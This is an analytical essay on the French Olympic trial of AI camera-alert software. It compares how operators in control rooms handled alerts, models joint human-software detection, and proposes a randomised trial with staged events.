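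A separate room makes it harder to allow for operators' mistakes. If an RATP operator wrongly dismisses an alert, control room staff never learn that there was one. The alert room could send them a list of recently dismissed alerts. They could ignore the list until a train driver reported someone on the line, and then reopen the relevant alert.

The French organisations had little time for a full design process. The ministry opened the tender in August 2023 and notified the winners in December, and operators were handling live alerts by April 2024. The prefecture's operators worked at the Olympics without an alert sound and asked for one afterwards. Cannes came closest to the standard's approach, since it used complaints from its first event to change the desk before the next.

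### Mannheim, Chicago and New Orleans

Other countries have put more or fewer people between the alert and the patrol. Police in Mannheim, Germany, have been testing behaviour detection software since late 2018 and are developing it with the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. The software analyses posture and movement to detect possible violence, such as punches and kicks, without identifying anyone. Alerts go to police staff in the command centre, who look at the scene and decide whether to send a patrol.

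This is close to the SNCF layout, with the check and the decision in one place. The events are harder to judge, though, because a raised arm may be a greeting, while a person on a railway track is in the wrong place whatever he is doing. The Comité d’évaluation notes that at Willesden Green in London, passengers several times set off an aggression alert just by lifting an arm. For such events, it matters a great deal that the person who decides can replay the seconds before the alert.

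Chicago's police have used small real-time crime centres inside their district stations since 2017. Officers and civilian analysts sat together with camera feeds, crime data and alerts from gunshot sensors. When a gunfire alert came in, staff could check nearby cameras and tell the patrol what to expect before it arrived. The alerts came from microphones, so we can learn about the layout of a room from these centres, but little about camera analysis.

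RAND, a research institute, evaluated Chicago's centers in *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Hollywood, McKay and colleagues, 2019). It found that they were associated with a fall in crime of an estimated 3% to 17%, depending on the type of crime. The districts received new technology, analysts and planning routines together, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from having the screens and the dispatching staff side by side.

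In New Orleans, facial recognition alerts reportedly reached officers without passing through a command room. *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), by MacMillan and Schaffer of The Washington Post, describes a private network with about 200 facial recognition cameras, run by the non-profit Project NOLA. When a camera matched a passer-by with someone on a watchlist, an app sent an alert to officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance had envisaged a slower procedure, in which police sent a picture of a particular suspect to a state centre and trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police superintendent paused the automatic alerts in April 2025, before the article appeared.

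Sending an alert to an officer's phone avoids the delay of a handover, and an officer who is already nearby may reach the person within a minute. But the officer has to judge the alert from a small picture while out in the street, without a colleague who can replay the recording or follow the person on the next camera. Phones would also be a poor way to deliver event alerts like those in the French trial, because nearly all of RATP's Olympic alerts would have interrupted guards unnecessarily.

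### Did putting the screens together help?

The Comité d'évaluation concludes that bringing the AI screens into command rooms, where organisations had done so, "helped to favour the complementarity" of ordinary cameras and AI cameras. This means that an operator can use one set of cameras to follow up what the other has found. It is a weaker claim than saying that the operator and the software detect more together than either would alone.

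The claim is plausible for cameras, and SNCF is the best example. Its operator sees an intruder on a camera with AI analysis and follows him on one without it, in the same program. Committee members made about thirty visits during the trial, where they could watch people doing this and see, without a controlled experiment, that one click is easier than a phone call.

But the organisations differed in too many ways for the committee to credit the layout with their results. The prefecture had its consoles in command rooms, yet its operators were less enthusiastic than RATP's, who worked in a separate room. Much of that difference may be due to the prefecture's temporary cameras and lack of practice. The prefecture also looked for fires and wrong-way movement, which RATP and SNCF left out because, Samarcq explains, stations have hardly any fixed walking direction and already have other reliable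 ways to detect a fire. Cannes used a different product and at first got far more alerts than anyone could check.

SNCF and RATP are the fairest pair to compare. Both used Wintics's software on up to 300 existing fixed cameras at a time and looked for the same four kinds of event, and their intrusion alerts were about equally accurate. If SNCF's operators had opened the right camera sooner or got help to the spot faster, the layout would be a likely reason. RATP says it halved the time from alert to intervention, but the committee doesn't give the original time or a comparable figure for SNCF. The numbers of interventions aren't a fair comparison either, because SNCF chose stations where staff were scarce, while RATP's stations had many security teams during the Games.

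RATP could have run the comparison itself. With one extra screen in the security control room, it could have sent the alerts there on some days and to the separate team on others, using the same cameras and settings. It could then have used the system's records to compare how long each group took to open the right picture and to send someone. RATP would also have needed to stage a few incidents on cameras without AI analysis, because the control room's staff might answer alerts faster but notice less of everything else.

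## Whether people and software together detect more than either alone

An operator usually misses an intruder because she is watching another camera. The software analyses all the cameras connected to it, but it may miss an intruder who is crouching in the dark. Since they fail for different reasons, each should detect some of what the other misses. But checking alerts takes attention, so the operator may detect less on the other cameras. Adding the software increases total detections only if its extra detections outnumber those the operator misses because she is checking alerts.

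### A simple model

An event is *covered* if it happens inside a detection zone and is of a kind the software looks for. Suppose operators detect a share *h* of events on their own, the software raises an alert for a share *m* of covered events, and operators act on a share *c* of the correct alerts.

The room misses a covered event only if the operator doesn't see it on her own and no alert leads her to it. The chance that she doesn't see it is 1 − *h*, and the chance that no alert leads her to it is 1 − *m* × *c*. If these failures are independent, so that the software is no more likely to miss the events that she misses, we can multiply them:

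joint detection = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *m* × *c*)

In an invented example, operators without alerts detect 30% of all events. Alerts take up some of their attention, so *h* falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The software reports 60% of covered events (*m* = 0.6), and operators act on 90% of the correct alerts (*c* = 0.9). Joint detection of covered events is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.46, or about 63%. That is more than double the original 30%, but detection of all other events has fallen to 20%.

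With these numbers, operators and software together detect more events than operators alone only if the software covers at least 23% of events. SNCF analysed about 300 of its 11,000 fixed cameras in Paris-region stations, or less than 3%. If events were spread evenly over all 11,000 cameras, total detection in the example would fall from 30% to about 21%. It would stay at 30% or above only if operators' own detection rate fell by no more than about one percentage point.

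SNCF was probably better off than in this calculation. It chose cameras where it expected trouble, and its operators received so few alerts that their own detection rate may hardly have changed. The calculation also counts a stolen phone and a person on the track equally, though a railway might accept missing several thefts to detect one more person on the track.

Operators and software are complementary only if they detect more together than either does alone. In the example, the software alone would detect 60% of covered events if guards responded to every alert without an operator checking it first, only slightly less than the 63% detected jointly. If operators wrongly dismissed one correct alert in five, joint detection would fall to 58%, below the software alone. But a fair comparison also has to count wasted callouts, because without operators, guards would respond to every false or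 irrelevant alert. At RATP, that would have meant 2,085 callouts during the Olympics instead of the 14 cases that operators passed on.

The share of correct alerts that operators act on, *c*, also depends on how many alerts they get. Officers at the Cannes film festival handled only 69% of their alerts, so *c* was probably no higher than 0.69 there. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite a survey in which network security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. They propose that a submarine's alert system hold back low-value alerts while the crew is busy, but they have not tested this.

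### When both miss the same events

The formula overestimates joint detection if operators and software tend to miss the same events. Suppose half of the covered events happen in good light and half in poor light. In good light, operators detect 40% on their own and the software reports 95%. In poor light, operators detect none and the software reports 25%. The averages are still 20% and 60%, as in the example, but joint detection drops from 63% to 57% because the software also reports most of the events that operators detect on their own.

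If the pattern were reversed, and operators detected 40% of the events in poor light and none in good light, joint detection would rise to almost 70%. In general, the formula's error equals the covariance between *h* and *m* × *c*, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across kinds of event.

Operators and software work from the same picture, so darkness, a dense crowd or a badly placed camera can cause both to miss an event. But in a large network, operators miss most events because they have not called up the camera, which has little to do with the light. Their misses may therefore be fairly independent of the software's.

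The benefit also depends on which cameras the software analyses. If a user organisation chooses the ones its operators already watch most, many alerts will be about things they have seen. It would gain more from cameras that operators rarely open. Conklin and colleagues likewise cite research in which people gain most from working with a machine when their errors differ from the machine's.

### What experiments with people and AI have found

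The largest body of evidence on whether people and AI perform better together than either alone comes from other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

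People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). On average, the AI helped people, but using only the stronger of the two would have given better results. The outcome varied a lot with the conditions:

| Condition | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
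|---|---|
| People better than the AI | *g* = 0.46 |
| AI better than the people | *g* = −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | *g* = −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | *g* = 0.19 (could be chance) |

In one of the studies, AI was right 73% of the time when recognising fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

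In a command room, an operator is much better than the software of 2024 at telling a bench from a suitcase, so her checks should make the alerts more accurate. But the software is probably better at noticing a person on one of 300 cameras, so if she carelessly dismisses a correct alert, she loses a detection that she would be unlikely to make herself.

Later research has not overturned the average result. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that the loss was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people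 alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

Only 171 of those 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 at each stage. The update also excluded simpler classifiers and covered systems quite unlike the French detection software, so the 2024 analysis is a closer match to that software.

The systems in the 2024 analysis only loosely resemble operators checking camera alerts. In more than 95% of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an operator does when checking an alert. But the participants already had the case in front of them. They didn't have to choose which of several hundred cameras to open, the task where alerts could help operators most.

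Camera software searches the feeds, and the operator judges the few pictures it picks out. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain (*g* = 0.22) that could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results, but they may have differed in other ways too.

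The average loss is therefore weak evidence against camera alerts. However, the analyses do show that a common kind of success, in which operators detect more with alerts than without, proves little. The software has helped those operators, but it might have helped more if they had dismissed fewer of its correct alerts.

### Vaires-sur-Marne and the railway tracks

The Paris police prefecture's most useful test was at the rowing site in Vaires-sur-Marne. The police used the cameras to watch closed areas on the other bank of the Marne, including an uninhabited island, rather than the venue or the nearby stations. Without a permanent patrol there, an intruder could easily have gone unnoticed.

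In the model, the software improves detection more in places that nobody is watching. If nobody is watching, *h* is close to zero, and software with the example's hit rate raises detection from almost nothing to 54%. At a gate where police officers already notice 95% of intruders, the same software would raise detection to about 98%.

The police could also check the site's many false alerts easily, by sending a drone before any officers. But the Comité d'évaluation attributes only one intervention at Vaires to the software. The committee's favourable view of the site depends more on the type of site than on how much the software detected.

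The government's Olympic delegation also considers the software most useful in large natural areas. It expects the 2030 Winter Games to need similar software, because the police will have to control access to wide stretches of mountain without fences. This use is reasonable to test, although snow and wildlife could cause new kinds of false alert.

Railway tracks have some of the same features. Most intrusions happen at night, on the tracks and the paths leading to them, where few passengers or staff would see anyone. SNCF and RATP told the Comité d'évaluation that the software let them detect people there more regularly, and six of SNCF's seven interventions were for intrusions. At the Porte de Versailles exhibition centre, the police also found camera alerts a useful addition to ordinary intrusion sensors, because an officer could see what had set off the alarm before deciding whether to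 send anyone.

The software added much less in crowded places full of police. During a test at the Yves-du-Manoir stadium on 29 July 2024, one camera faced a side entrance that police officers were already guarding, so it could show whether the software worked but couldn't help the officers. At the Cannes film festival, all the people the software detected in closed areas were security staff from the festival building.

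Crowd density alerts had a similar problem, because crowds form at exits and ticket counters, where staff are usually present and would react without an alert. According to the Comité d'évaluation, these alerts also helped the transport companies notice broken ticket machines and obstacles. That may be valuable to a railway, but the law allowed the software only for security.

Nobody ran any of these sites without the software for comparison. When the committee counts situations that "would not have been detected" otherwise, it is judging what guards, train drivers or passengers would have noticed. That judgement is easier to accept for an empty island than for a busy station like the Gare du Nord.

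### Help has to arrive in time

As the Comité d'évaluation stresses, an alert is useful only if someone can respond in time. We can add this to the model by multiplying the detection rate by the share of detected events that staff reach in time. Suppose operators detect 30% of intrusions and guards reach a quarter of those in time, or 7.5% of all intrusions. Software that raises detection to 63% would increase this to about 16%. Doubling the share that guards reach in time, with detection still at 30%, would increase it to 15%. Doing both would increase it to about 32%. A town choosing between software and another patrol should therefore find out whether it loses more events at detection or at response.

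Whether alerts help also depends on the kind of event. The committee doubts that firearm alerts would help much, even if they were accurate. The software can detect a gun only once it is visible, and by then only a very fast police response could prevent a shooting.

In places without guards, a railway could still use the alerts to learn where people trespass and post staff there later. The committee points out that this would not be detection "in real time", which is what the law authorises.

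### What the French trial did not measure

The French user organisations counted alerts carefully but seldom looked for events that had produced none. As a result, they cannot fill in the model:

| Quantity | What the French trial recorded |
|---|---|
| Share of events that operators detect without alerts | Nothing |
| Share that they detect on their own once they also handle alerts | Nothing |
| Share of covered events that the software reports | Both of two known police patrols at Vaires; a search of incident reports at SNCF |
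| Share of correct alerts that operators act on | Logs of alerts, but no published check for wrong dismissals |
| Share of events that staff reach in time | A few interventions, and RATP's claim to have halved its response time |

Two patrols at Vaires are too few to give a good estimate of the software's hit rate. A detector that reported only half of all patrols would still report both a quarter of the time. To show with reasonable confidence that the hit rate is above 90%, the police would need about 29 intrusions in a row without a miss. A few officers could provide those in an afternoon by repeatedly walking into the detection zone, but the result would apply only to that place and that weather.

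The Comité d'évaluation hoped that staff would test the software by leaving objects behind, simulating the start of a fire or entering closed areas. The organisations said they lacked time and resources. The committee found this understandable for crowd movements, which take many people to stage, but less so for other events.

RATP wanted to run simulations of crowd movements, but it had no direct access to the supplier because the interior ministry managed the contract. In London, police visited Willesden Green station outside opening hours and held weapons up to the cameras to train the software to recognise them. A team that can arrange this for training could also use staged tests to count missed detections.

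Without a hit rate, an operator doesn't know what to conclude when the software raises no alert. At the Porte de Versailles, police looking for people flying drones without permission used the software to monitor closed areas and narrow down the search. It raised no alerts. The areas may have been empty, but if the software missed half of all intruders, the lack of alerts gave the police much less reason to search elsewhere.

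### A trial that would settle the question

A command room could test whether operators and software together detect more than either alone by staging events over several months. Staff in ordinary clothes would leave suitcases in station halls or enter closed corridors at random times and places. Operators would know that some events were staged, but not which ones.

The user organisation would sort its cameras into similar pairs and randomly choose one camera from each pair to connect to the software. It would also randomly choose the shifts on which operators receive alerts. Operators would need to know whether alerts were on and which cameras were covered, because otherwise they couldn't rely on the software. On the other shifts, the software would keep running and store its alerts without showing them to anyone. These alerts would show what the software would have detected alone and how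 many callouts it would have caused.

One person in the room would have the schedule of staged events and stop the dispatcher from sending a patrol when an operator reported one. The team should not stage guns, because of how police in Baltimore County responded to a crisp packet mistaken for a gun. It could stage track intrusions only where no trains were running.

Afterwards, scorers would decide whether the operator had detected each event, perhaps requiring that she opened the right camera and correctly reported the event within three minutes. A technician would first remove the alerts from the records so that the scorers didn't know which kind of shift they were scoring. This matters most for vague reports, such as "someone near the platform end", which a scorer who believes in the software might count more generously. The records would also show how long each report took.

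The number of staged events depends on the size of the difference that the trial has to detect. For two detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number needed in each kind of shift is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding one that does. With the model's invented numbers, detecting the rise from 30% to 63% on covered cameras takes about 32 events in each kind of shift. Detecting the fall from 30% to 20% on uncovered cameras takes about 290. A small trial would therefore probably find the benefit of the alerts but miss the harm, even if the harm was larger overall.

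Outcomes on the same shift are not fully independent, because a tired operator may miss every event. If the team stages two uncovered events per shift and their outcomes are slightly correlated (0.1), it needs about 10% more uncovered events, or 320 on shifts with alerts and 320 on shifts without. That requires 160 shifts of each kind, which would take about 107 days in one room with three shifts a day, or 27 days in four rooms. Adding one covered event per shift would bring the total to 960 events.

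The 160 covered events in each kind of shift are five times the minimum, so the team could compare several types of event separately. The team should also involve as many operators as possible and have each work both kinds of shift. SNCF's trial had eight video operators, and results from eight volunteers might not apply to their colleagues.

Three staged events per shift could make operators more watchful than usual, since people are better at spotting things they see often. This would raise detection on both kinds of shift and might hide part of the software's benefit. Staging fewer events per shift would be more realistic, but the trial would take longer. Such a trial could not have fitted into a festival or football match, but the authorisations French law has allowed since 2026 at permanently exposed sites would leave enough time.

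If a room assigns someone to the alerts full time, as the Paris police did, its trial should also include shifts in which that person watches cameras without receiving alerts. Otherwise the trial would compare a room that has software and an extra operator with a room that has neither, and some of the improvement might come from the extra operator.
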